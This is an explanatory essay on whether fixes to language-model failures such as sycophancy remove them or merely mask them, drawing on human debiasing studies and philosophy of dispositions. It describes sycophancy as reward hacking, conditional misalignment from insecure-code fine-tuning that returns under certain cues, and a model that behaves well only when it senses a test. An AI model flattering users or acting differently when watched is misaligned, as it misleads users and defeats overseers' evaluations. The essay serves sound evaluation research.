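# Removing a Model Failure versus Masking It: Evidence from Human Debiasing and from Language Models

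## How language models are corrected, and what a cognitive bias is

Language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model failure is a recurring kind of wrong or harmful output, such as repeating the same reasoning error across thousands of conversations, treating one social group worse than another, or acting against the wishes of the people the model works for. Developers test for failures and apply fixes. A fix is any change to the model or its prompt after which the failure no longer appears on the test in use. It may have removed the failure from the model, or only stopped it from showing on that test. Psychologists face the same uncertainty with people. A training course can get someone to avoid a known error of judgement on the exercises, but psychologists don't yet know whether that person will avoid it two months later on a different problem.

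In one example of a model failure, a user writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model answers 5, although it answers 6 when nobody suggests otherwise. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines as a tendency to agree with users' beliefs whether or not they are accurate. The subtraction example comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), which also includes a similar-looking case of genuine agreement, in which the user says 6 and the model says 6. A good fix for sycophancy doesn't change the model's answer in this second case.

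### Weights, activations and training

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The program running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model answers questions the same way, by continuing the text. After "18 − 12 =", a competent model puts nearly all the probability on "6". A sycophantic model moves probability from "6" to "5" if the words "I believe it is 5" appear earlier in the text.

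The program that computes these probabilities is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is called a weight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Large models have billions of weights; GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next unless somebody trains the model further. Activations are the numbers that the units produce as the network processes a particular text, so they are computed anew for each input. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer adds to a running set of activations, so a researcher can read or alter them partway through the computation without changing the weights. Chen and colleagues increase and decrease sycophancy by altering activations.

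Training is the adjustment of weights. Its first and by far its largest stage is pretraining, in which the network reads an enormous body of text and tries to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text that begins with a start marker $x_0$ and continues with the tokens $x_1$ to $x_m$, Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the score as

$$\log \Pr(x_1 \mid x_0) + \log \Pr(x_2 \mid x_0, x_1) + \dots + \log \Pr(x_m \mid x_0, \dots, x_{m-1}).$$

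Each term is the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A term is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and steeply negative when it is very low. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the total, over all the texts, as large as possible. No person has to mark the answers, because the text supplies them. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model, which continues text in the style of its training data. The internet contains many examples of people correcting each other and of people giving way, so a base model has examples of both to draw on.

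Developers turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train it from the same weights on much less data. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, the data are demonstrations, each a prompt paired with the response a good assistant would give. The score is calculated as above, but only over the tokens of the response. For example, if the prompt in which the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 is paired with the response "6", fine-tuning raises the probability of "6" after that prompt. The calculation does not specify how the network should arrive at "6" internally, which is much of why fixes are hard to judge.

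Fine-tuning needs only tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, and sometimes far fewer, whereas pretraining uses billions or trillions of tokens. Xiao and Zhu give the common explanation that the model acquired the relevant knowledge in pretraining and fine-tuning activates it. If that is right, a small amount of training might also suppress an unwanted behavior without removing it. The explanation does not show that this happens, but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

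A demonstration shows the model one good response but not how much worse another response would be. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds that information. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how this method produced InstructGPT. The developers first fine-tuned a language model on demonstrations. People then compared its outputs, and the developers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

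If the people who compare outputs like to hear that they are right, the reward model will give high scores to agreement, and the language model will learn to agree more. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, treat sycophancy as a basic form of reward hacking, in which the model gains approval in a way its developers did not intend. Human feedback may not be the only cause. In the earlier work reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), some researchers found the tendency already in pretraining, while others found little of it until later stages.

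### Two ways to correct a wrong agreement

The quickest way to stop the model from answering 5 is to change its prompt. In few-shot prompting, the developer puts worked examples into the prompt ahead of the user's message. In one example, the user might say that 7 + 5 is 13 and get the response 12. In another, the user might say that the capital of France is London and get the response Paris. The model then tends to follow the same pattern when it answers the real question. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper that popularized the method, typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit. Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights, so if the developer removes the examples, the model behaves as it did before.

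Fine-tuning takes more work and lasts longer. Wei and colleagues devised a method that researchers still use as a baseline, for instance in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026). They start from 17 public datasets of labeled sentences, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. From a sentence and its label they build a true claim ("this movie is great" is positive sentiment) or a false one (the same sentence is *not* positive sentiment). They then put the claim in a fixed template, in which an invented linguistics professor gives a name, age and university, agrees or disagrees with the claim, and asks the model to choose between "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree". They always train the model to give the correct answer, which the professor's opinion does not predict because the professor is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

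Before training, Wei and colleagues test the model on each claim without the professor's opinion and discard the claims it gets wrong. They reason that a model cannot learn to favour the truth over an opinion on claims it cannot classify correctly, and that training on such claims might teach it to answer at random, because the "right" answers would follow no pattern it could detect. They mix the remaining data with ordinary fine-tuning data at a ratio of five to one and train for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for their smallest model.

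A training distribution is the range of inputs a model received in training, together with how often it received each kind. A new film review in the professor template lies inside the distribution of this fine-tuning set. The claim that 1 + 1 = 956446, which Wei and colleagues use as a test, lies outside it in subject because the set contains no arithmetic, although the lettered choices and the professor who states an opinion are familiar. A user who gives no name, offers no options and starts insisting on 5 only in the fourth message is further outside. The boundary is not sharp, so calling an input "outside the training distribution" is of little use without specifying which training is meant, how the input differs and by how much. Arithmetic is common in pretraining text, for example, so the subject of the false sum is new only relative to the fine-tuning data. Xiao and Zhu note that fine-tuning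 data cannot be expected to cover every task people will later give a model. Developers rely on the training to carry over to the other tasks.

Suppose a model gave in to the user on 60 of 100 test questions before the fix and on none after it. Several quite different changes could have produced that score.

After training, a model may flip its answers less often because the user's claim carries less weight, which is the hoped-for change. It may also flip less often because it has become surer of its own answers to this kind of question, while the claim carries as much weight as before. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* explains that an answer flips only when the influence of the suggestion exceeds the firmness with which the model held the answer, so a count of flips mixes the two. To use invented numbers, suppose the user's claim has a strength of 3 and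 the model holds "18 − 12 is 6" with a strength of 2, so the model gives way. If training on many sums raises the strength of its answers to sums to 5, the model stands firm on every sum in the test, although the claim's strength is still 3. It still gives way on the boiling point of an obscure solvent, which it holds with a strength of 2.

The model may instead have learned a rule that is too narrow, such as disregarding opinions only when a professor offers them above two lettered choices, or one that is too broad, such as always contradicting the user. If the user is wrong in all 100 test questions, the test can't detect the broad rule, because a model that always contradicts the user never agrees with an error. Detecting it requires cases where the user correctly says 6, and the professor who is sometimes right provides them. The network may also still arrive at 5 first and replace it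 with 6 in a later step, in which case disturbing that step could make the model answer 5.

All of these models score the same on the 100 questions. Their differences show only on other questions, in their activations, or after further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. One instance of this gap is that a model can get a clean score whether a fix removed its failure or masked it.

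### Cognitive bias and debiasing

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency in human judgement that pulls decisions away from what would be accurate or best. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, write that most people err in the same direction in the same kind of situation, and that the biased answer feels natural to them. Some psychologists object to the word "error" because a quick rule of thumb can be a sensible use of limited time and attention. In psychology, "bias" can also mean favouring one social group over another. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, distinguish the two meanings but note that both kinds of bias often involve being influenced by information that should not affect the decision.

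Anchoring is a familiar cognitive bias. A used-car buyer who thinks the sticker price is too high works down from it to a figure that seems fair. If the sticker had shown a lower price, the "fair" figure would have been lower too, for the same car. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, gives the classic description of anchoring. People start from an initial value and usually adjust it too little, so different starting points lead to different estimates. Because a sticker price may tell the buyer something about the car, Tversky and Kahneman took their starting numbers from a wheel of fortune. People watched it spin before estimating quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, and the number on the wheel still influenced their estimates.

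As in the subtraction example, something that comes before the question affects the answer when it should not. The likeness has limits, though. A user's opinion should carry no weight on 18 − 12, but it is often real evidence on other subjects, and a model that ignored it on every subject would be worse.

Debiasing is the attempt to reduce such effects. Axt and To sort the methods by what they change, and the division most relevant to language models is between methods that change how a decision is set up and methods that change the person making it. If a friend covers the sticker until the buyer has written down an estimate, the buyer cannot anchor on it, but is as prone to anchoring as before and will do it at the next dealer. Putting worked examples in a prompt is roughly this kind of fix. Debiasing training is supposed to change the person, as fine-tuning changes a model's weights. *How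 to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research* describes a brief version in which people answer three questions that each invite a well-known bias, receive the correct answers with an explanation of each bias, and write down what they have learned. Other courses use videos or purpose-built games. A common technique is to have people ask themselves why their first judgement might be wrong.

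Most researchers then test their trainees immediately, on the type of problem used in the training. Korteling and colleagues argue that this is not enough evidence, because training has practical value only if its effect lasts and extends to decisions unlike the exercises. Nearly the same objection applies to the 100 questions.

People can forget their training over time, but a model with fixed weights does not change. The closest equivalent to forgetting in a model is further training, which can overwrite what it learned earlier. Models also have an advantage as research subjects, because researchers can keep a copy from before the fix and put the same question to both versions. Once a person has been trained, the untrained version is no longer available for comparison. These differences affect how the tests must be designed, but the same question applies to both. People trained out of a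 bias may show it again when the problem, the setting or the time they have to think changes, and corrected models need to be tested for whether their failures return in the same way.

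## What it means to remove a failure and what it means to mask one

To tell whether a fix has removed a failure or masked it, a tester needs failure rates from more than one condition. A condition is everything the tester sets before the model answers, including the subject of the question, the wording around it and how much the model may write before it commits to an answer. $R(\text{model}, \text{condition})$ is the share of answers that show the failure when a given model is tested under a given condition. For the invented model whose wrong agreements fell from 60 in 100 to none, $R(\text{original}, \text{usual test})$ is about 0.6 and $R(\text{fixed}, \text{usual test})$ is about 0. The tester would have to run a separate test to find $R(\text{fixed}, \text{fourth message})$, the rate when the user starts insisting on a wrong answer only in the fourth message.

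### Removal, masking and the comparison model

A fix makes $R$ low on the usual test, where "low" means below some threshold $\varepsilon$, say 1%. Removal is a stronger claim. Let $F$ be a family of conditions that the tester states in advance, with the usual test among them. A fix has removed the failure over $F$ if

$$R(\text{fixed}, c) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every condition } c \text{ in } F,$$

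and if the failure also returns no more easily than it would arise in a comparison model. A comparison model is one that researchers have treated in the same way but that never had the failure. "Easily" refers to how much further training it takes to bring $R$ up to some agreed level.

A fix has masked the failure if $R$ is low on the usual test but high under at least one other condition in which the model is not asked to produce the failure. If the comparison model fails just as often under that condition, the condition is a hard one, and the failure there is not necessarily left over from before the fix.

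*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. Fine-tuning a model on computer code with security holes can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. When the training prompts request the flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, the bad behavior seems to go away. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained this way, gave almost no bad answers to ordinary questions. But when the same questions were wrapped in a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were bad on average. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the note, so the note alone does not produce the failure. The effect is not universal, since GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the note.

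Researchers can easily make a comparison model when they put the failure into the model themselves, as here. Finding one is much harder when the failure may begin in pretraining, because every large model has gone through pretraining. The problem is worse in psychology, where nobody can recruit a group that never had any tendency to anchor. The control group in a debiasing study has the bias but did not get the training, so it shows only whether the training had an effect. Studies of people can therefore check the first half of the definition of removal, but they have no obvious way to check the second.

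The two definitions do not cover every case. Suppose a fixed model passes under every condition in $F$, but ten examples of sycophancy are enough to make it sycophantic again, while the comparison model needs a thousand. The fix has not removed the failure, and some of it remains in the weights, but no condition in $F$ has shown that the fix masked it.

Masking comes in at least two forms. In a conditional failure, $R$ is high when certain cues, such as the note about class materials, are present in the input and low when they are absent. In an override, the faulty first response still arises but a later step corrects it, as when a network arrives at 5 and then replaces it with 6. One model can have both, because a conditional failure is defined by failure rates and an override by the process that produces the answer. For example, if the correcting step works only when the prompt offers lettered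 choices, the model will fail whenever they are missing. A conditional failure can also occur without an override, if the network produces 6 directly in one setting and 5 directly in another.

### The packed glass

"Masking" is already a technical term in the philosophy of dispositions, which are properties like fragility or solubility that a thing can have without showing them. A fragile glass in protective packing would not break if struck, but it still seems fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) includes this case among the counterexamples to the Simple Conditional Analysis, the natural view that a fragile glass is one that would break if struck. These counterexamples have led many philosophers to give up the analysis.

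*How To Speak of The Colors* (Johnston) explains how packing protects a glass cup. When a cup shatters, a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many more bonds break. A support inside the cup prevents the deformation, so the process stops after its first stage. The support does not change the glass itself. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) calls such interference an antidote, by analogy with medical antidotes, which can change the body so that a poison does no harm, without changing the poison.

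Worked examples in a prompt are a mask in this sense, because they leave the weights alone. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it looks more like what glass-blowers do when they anneal a new joint, which actually makes the joint less fragile. Lewis mentions this case in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). But fine-tuning might instead build into the weights something that works like packing around a fragile glass, and philosophers disagree about whether packing that is part of the object can count as a mask.

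Johnston's definition rules out internal masks, because the cause that keeps the glass from breaking has to be extrinsic to it. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, likewise argue that a person cannot have a straightforward disposition to follow a rule if that person's other, fairly permanent dispositions mask it. Ashwell, in *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), argues that anyone who accepts masks should accept internal ones. A poisonous berry with an indigestible skin supports Ashwell's view, because people can swallow it whole without harm, but it would be odd to call it harmless.

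Who is right about the word makes little difference to judging a fix, because both sides can agree on what a tester needs to know, which is that the berry is safe with its skin whole and dangerous with its skin broken. It is more important to be clear about which object is under discussion. Turyn points out in *On dispositional masks* that the glass together with its bubble wrap is not disposed to break when dropped, although the glass alone is. Similarly, a company that always runs a model with the same protective prompt can truthfully say that its product does not fail, but not that the model does not.

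### Why both notions are relative and come in degrees

Some philosophers defend the simple analysis by describing the disposition more specifically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on dispositions, Choi and Gundersen hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, but is disposed to break when struck *without packing*. One could similarly describe a fixed model as having no tendency to agree with professors whose views appear above lettered choices and a strong tendency to agree with everybody else. This description leaves the values of $R$ unchanged.

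Bird objects that nobody can write every exception into the description of a disposition. "Disposed to kill if swallowed without an antidote" requires a list of all the antidotes, which no one has. Similarly, nobody can list every cue that might bring sycophancy back in a model. A finite set of tests can therefore support the claim that a fix removed a failure over $F$, but not the claim that it removed the failure under all conditions.

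This makes the choice of $F$ important. If $F$ contains only film reviews in the professor template, almost any competent fine-tuning will count as removal, but if it contains everything people might type, perhaps nothing will. Philosophers of action draw a related distinction between local and global abilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a tennis player who can hit a serve only when there is little wind, a good court and no distraction has a local ability, while a global ability works across a wide range of circumstances. After a fix, a model's ability to stand by a correct answer may be local in the same way. Since a developer could make the claim of removal true by choosing a small enough family, $F$ ought to reflect how people will use the model, and the developer ought to choose it before seeing the results.

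Dispositions also come in degrees. One glass can be more fragile than another, and a plain "would break if struck" has no room for that. Manley and Wasserman, whose account the encyclopedia also covers, say instead that a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of being struck. A more fragile thing would break in more of them. The standard complaint is that the possible cases are infinite in number and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. A tester has an easier job, because $F$ can be a finite list. If condition $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of expected use, the overall failure rate is

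$$\sum_{c \in F} w_c \, R(\text{model}, c).$$

An average like this can look very good even when the rate in one rare condition is very bad, so it makes sense to report the worst condition's rate as well.

Turyn adds that a mask need not be perfect. If a bare glass breaks in 50% of drops and a wrapped one in 20%, the wrapping masks the glass's fragility. It would also count as a mask if the wrapped glass were damaged just as often but only chipped. Similarly, a sycophantic model can fail less severely, for example by answering that 18 − 12 is 6 but that 5 is a reasonable way to see it. Counting right and wrong answers misses this difference, so graders have to score how bad each answer is.

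### A tendency to fail and the ability to fail

The failures at issue are tendencies, or dispositions, which differ from abilities. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that each can occur without the other. A person may be able to dance a samba while reciting the alphabet but have no disposition to do so. Many people are disposed to miss their first deadlines, but we wouldn't call that an ability. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the example of a disposition to let implicit bias influence one's judgement, which is not ordinarily an ability either.

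A model that answers 5 because the user has asked it to play a flatterer is using an ability. A novelist may want this, and a perfectly honest model could have a "failure" rate of 100% under such a request. The definition of masking therefore excludes conditions in which the user asks for the failure. A fix for sycophancy can leave the model able to write sycophantic dialogue.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the distinction into mathematics. They use "capability" for what a model can do and "propensity" for what it tends to do. More capability only ever helps on a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. They therefore give each task a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and make the chance of success for a model with propensity $\theta$ proportional to

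$$\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, and $a$ sets how steeply. The first factor falls towards zero when the propensity is too weak for the task, and the second when it is too strong, so the product peaks halfway between the limits. (The full model also rescales the product so that its peak is always 1.) If $\theta$ is the tendency to agree with users, a model far above the band agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, and a model far below it contradicts a user who correctly says 6. A fix for one of these failures can overshoot the band and cause the other.

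The width of the band also matters for testing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that is biased toward red and has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds \$100 and the blue one \$101, even a slight bias leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds \$200, the system can have a much stronger bias and still choose correctly. Similarly, a model with a mild tendency to agree will still reject the false sum 1 + 1 = 956446. A fixed model that gets only such items right may still have much of its sycophancy, which would show up on questions where the wrong answer is nearly as plausible as the right one.

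### Three hard cases

Role-play may show only that a model can behave badly on request, but it isn't always clear which prompts count as a request. Dubiński and colleagues tried a range of system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) on versions of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on insecure code. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is plainly a request for bad behavior, whereas "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" is not. Another prompt, an instruction to tell it like it is and not worry about offending the politically correct, could be read as a hint to behave badly.

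Comparison models help show whether a doubtful prompt causes the failure by itself. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code became misaligned under the truth-seeking prompt or the plain-speaking one, so those prompts do not account for the failure by themselves. When a comparison model does fail, the prompt may be responsible. Johnston describes a similar case, which he calls mimicking. A gold chalice isn't fragile, but it shatters whenever someone drops it because an angel who finds it garish breaks it.

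Researchers who measure propensities use this flexibility. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes using system prompts to shift a model to different levels of a trait, on a scale from −3 to +3. A score obtained this way measures the model together with its prompt, and is weak evidence of the model's level of the trait without one.

Visual illusions raise a different difficulty, because whether the failure has gone depends on what we count as the failure. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the fins on their ends point in opposite directions. Someone who has measured the lines will say they are equal but still see them as unequal. If the failure was the wrong answer, $R$ for this drawing has dropped to zero, but if it was the wrong appearance, nothing has changed. This is about as pure an override as one could find, and it may be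 very reliable. Hurrying the person probably won't bring back the wrong answer for such a familiar drawing, though showing the same effect in an unfamiliar picture might.

A perfectly reliable override would therefore pass every outward test in $F$ and look like removal, even though the faulty response still arises each time. Bird's example of an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin shows the same problem. The man is still irascible if he feels the anger coming and bites his tongue, but he temporarily stops being irascible if he quickly takes a drug that makes him placid. The other dinner guests would see the same calm man in both cases. Researchers can examine a language model more directly by disabling a suspected correcting step and checking whether the model outputs 5. So $F$ should include alterations to the model's activations whenever the claim is that a fix left no override behind.

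The third case is a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Johnston imagines a shy chameleon that is green in the dark but senses when someone is about to look at it and instantly turns red. By the definitions above, such a model has a conditional failure. It is an unusually bad one because the cue is the absence of any sign of testing, which is present in nearly all ordinary use. $R(\text{model}, \text{ordinary use})$ is hard to measure because the measurement is liable to change the condition. Johnston mentions a similar problem with rhodopsin, a light-sensitive chemical in the eye that is crimson until good light bleaches it. We can still see the crimson in light too dim to bleach it. The closest equivalent for a model is a test that looks like ordinary use.

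### What 800 clean answers rule out

Dubiński and colleagues put eight questions to each model and sample 100 answers to each, which makes 800 answers. Suppose all 800 are clean. The true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely will sometimes get through 800 answers by luck. If the answers are independent, the chance of that is $(1-p)^{800}$. The usual upper bound is the rate at which such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

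$$(1-p)^{800} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/800} \approx \frac{3}{800} \approx 0.4\%.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The same $3/n$ shortcut works for any large number of clean samples.

Now suppose the fixed model has a conditional failure. The cue occurs in 1% of the inputs people send, and when it occurs the model fails 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2%, which is below the bound, so a clean result would be no surprise. The chance that 800 randomly chosen inputs produce no failure at all is

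$$(1 - 0.002)^{800} \approx 0.20.$$

Suppose a model fails on 0.2% of random inputs but on 20% of inputs that contain a certain cue. A test of 800 random inputs would miss the failure about one time in five. In a service that handles a million such inputs a day, the model would fail about 2,000 times daily. If the tester puts the cue into every input, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 inputs is $0.8^{100}$, or about 2 in 10 billion. The tester needs 14 inputs with the cue, or about 1,500 random ones, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

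The calculation makes the random test look better than it is, because it assumes that the 800 inputs are a fair sample of what people send. A hundred answers to each of eight fixed questions are not a fair sample, and the bound of 0.4% applies only to those eight questions. If none of them contains the cue, the test will miss the failure however many answers the tester collects. The calculation also makes the test with the cue look better than it may be, since 20% is a high failure rate. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. With a cue from the code training present, the failure rate was 0.41%. At that rate, a hundred samples containing the cue would miss the failure about two times in three.

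### Kinds of retest

A tester can get the large gain from adding the cue only after guessing what the cue is. Researchers therefore retest people and models by changing one thing at a time, which they choose based on what they suspect the fix has left behind.

| Retest | What the researchers change | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | They test people again after weeks or months | The effect of the training has faded |
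| New task | They use problems that differ in kind from the training problems | The training taught too narrow a rule |
| Restored cue | They put a feature of the original training back into the input | The model has a conditional failure |
| Less time | They make people answer fast, or cut the reasoning a model may write first | An override needs that time to work |
| Internal reading | They read a model's activations, for instance with a probe (a small classifier trained on them), or alter them | The faulty response still arises inside the model |
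| Retraining | They train the model further and measure the relearning savings, the share of the original training effort it is now spared | The weights have kept something of the failure |

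## Does debiasing training last and carry over to new situations in people?

For decades, most psychologists who studied debiasing doubted that training could do much. Fischhoff's early review (1982) described mostly disappointing results, and Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman (2009) and Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), were not much more hopeful. According to *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), older studies found that training reliably improved people's reasoning on the kind of problem it covered. It often failed on other problems unless it was as long as a statistics course or the trainees knew they were being tested. Long training does seem to help. Axt and To describe social science students who reasoned better about statistics in their last year of college than in their first, though this improvement came after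 years of study.

Kahneman explained the failures by saying that trained people can recognise and correct a bias when something prompts them to, but that everyday life contains no such prompts. If he is right, training produces what would be called a conditional failure in a model, because trained people do well only when something reminds them, which rarely happens.

The benefits of training can also become narrower with time. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which Fong and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample is a better guide to a population than a small one. Each person learned it through examples from one of two subject areas and was tested in both. Right after the training, it made no difference which area a person had studied. Two weeks later, people did better in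 the area they had studied, so a test given only on the first day would have missed the narrowing.

### Few studies, but little sign of relapse

Korteling and colleagues searched for experiments that tested whether debiasing training lasts and carries over to new situations. Tests of retention had to measure a named cognitive bias at least 14 days after the training. Tests of far transfer had to measure real behavior in a realistic setting unlike the training, without people knowing what the researchers were measuring. Of 52 articles, 12 qualified, reporting 17 experiments in total. All 12 measured retention, and one, by Sellier and colleagues, also measured far transfer. The reviewers excluded six other articles because they measured only near transfer, such as performance on a fresh set of similar questions.

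The 12 studies are also very similar. Eleven of them covered the same six biases and tested games or videos, largely from a single research program funded by the US intelligence community. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

Bias scores mostly did not climb back in the weeks after training. Most of the game studies still found less bias after 8 or 12 weeks than before the training. In one of them, by Dunbar and colleagues, scores after 8 weeks were not significantly different from those on the day of training. Some effects did fade. Lee and colleagues found that a slideshow and a game each lost much of their effect within 4 weeks when used alone, but not when used together. Clegg and colleagues found that a video reduced projection bias (assuming that other people think and feel as you do) on the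 day but not 12 weeks later, whereas the effect of their game lasted.

Korteling and colleagues are also doubtful because they think many biases come from the way brains are built and so will resist training. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what better experiments would find, and these 12 studies did not show it. Their worry about unpublished failures is harder to answer. If researchers tended not to publish when their training did nothing, the published studies would look like this even if most training were useless.

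### Two games and two videos

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two of the 17 experiments in Korteling's review. The researchers recruited people in Pittsburgh, measured their biases, and randomly assigned them to play a detective game for about an hour or watch a half-hour instructional video. They measured the biases again immediately afterwards, and then online after 8 weeks in the first experiment and 12 weeks in the second.

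The first experiment covered confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks), the fundamental attribution error (explaining what people do by their character and neglecting their situation) and the bias blind spot (thinking one is less biased than other people). The second covered anchoring, projection and judging probability by resemblance to a typical case. The video explained the biases and suggested ways to avoid them. In the game, players made decisions that tended to elicit the biases, then learned how biased they had been and practised on further problems.

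| Training | Drop in overall bias, same day | Drop in overall bias, follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, experiment 1 | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| Video, experiment 1 | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Game, experiment 2 | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Video, experiment 2 | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

The games kept about three quarters of their immediate effect. That is impressive for an hour's training, but it probably overstates what the training did, because neither experiment had an untrained group and people may improve on bias questions just from answering them repeatedly. In a study by Rhodes and colleagues, included in Korteling's review, people who watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it. This improvement was smaller than the games', so practice doesn't explain all of the games' effect. About a fifth of Morewedge's participants also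 didn't complete the follow-up, and those who did may have been more motivated.

The anchoring result deserves less trust than the others. Korteling and colleagues point out that the answers to the anchoring questions were hardly consistent with one another, so it is unclear what the questionnaire measured. They draw no conclusion about anchoring from any of the studies.

The confirmation bias results are more informative, because the questionnaire covered six forms of the bias and the game taught only three. Morewedge and colleagues found nearly equal improvement on the day, 0.78 standard deviations for the taught forms and 0.79 for the untaught ones. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.24 and 0.65. It is odd that the improvement faded more on the taught forms, but I would not draw conclusions from it, since the two sets of questions may simply differ in difficulty. The improvement on the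 untaught forms suggests that players did more than memorise procedures, though all six forms were questionnaire problems, so this is near transfer.

Right after the first experiment's training, the video group was better than the game group at recognising the biases and telling them apart, scoring 69 against 59 out of 100, but it was also more biased. Testing whether people can name a bias is evidently a poor substitute for testing whether they can avoid it.

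Aczel and colleagues had less success with a broader course. They spent three hours teaching students about ten biases, asking them to work out what superficially different examples had in common, because earlier work suggested that people remember a principle better if they discover it themselves. The 154 participants included a group with no training. Four weeks later, the course had improved performance only on statistical problems, such as sample size, and only when the researchers combined the scores for four biases. It had no detectable lasting effect on sunk costs, framing, overconfidence or any other single bias.

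### A business case without a warning

The one far-transfer study addressed the reminder objection directly. Sellier and colleagues offered the first of the two games to graduate business students at HEC Paris, who signed up for sessions spread over 20 days. During the same weeks, the students solved a business case in one of their regular courses. Some had played the game by then and some had not. The case was not on the syllabus, different staff ran the game and the course, and nobody told the students that the two were connected until the experiment was over.

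The case is modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The student runs a car racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. The possible winnings make racing the better choice if engine failure is unlikely. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and it seems inconclusive. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without failures. Only a student who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold. A student who wants to race and looks only at the first graph will probably race.

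Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 trained students. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate. The article as first printed gives the reduction as 29%, which is still repeated, but the abstract now on the journal's website gives 19%, which matches the percentages. Korteling and colleagues misread the 19% as the share of students in whom the training had carried over, and call it too low to be substantial. The 19% is the relative reduction in the group's rate of choosing to race, and doesn't measure how many students the training changed.

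More than half of the trained students still made the wrong choice. A model that failed this often after a correction would not count as fixed, so the human evidence is mostly about how much of a partial improvement lasts, not whether a failure returns after it has been eliminated.

The students chose their own sessions, so the better decision makers may have trained earlier. The trained group scored somewhat higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the game could have caused that. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for that test and for grades. It also remained when they compared only students who played within three days before or after the case, who ought to be much alike. In that comparison, 48.0% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7% of the untrained students. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, but random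 assignment would have been better.

The study is weaker evidence on retention than on transfer. Among students who had trained at most 11 days before the case, 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had trained 43 to 52 days before. The researchers found no significant difference between these groups and conclude that the effect had not weakened. But 48.0% of the three-day group and 72% of the untrained students raced, so the rate rose with time since training, as it would if the effect gradually faded. The groups overlap and are small, so this could be chance. The 57 students' advantage of 9 points over the untrained group has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 24 points, which is compatible with both no fading and complete relapse.

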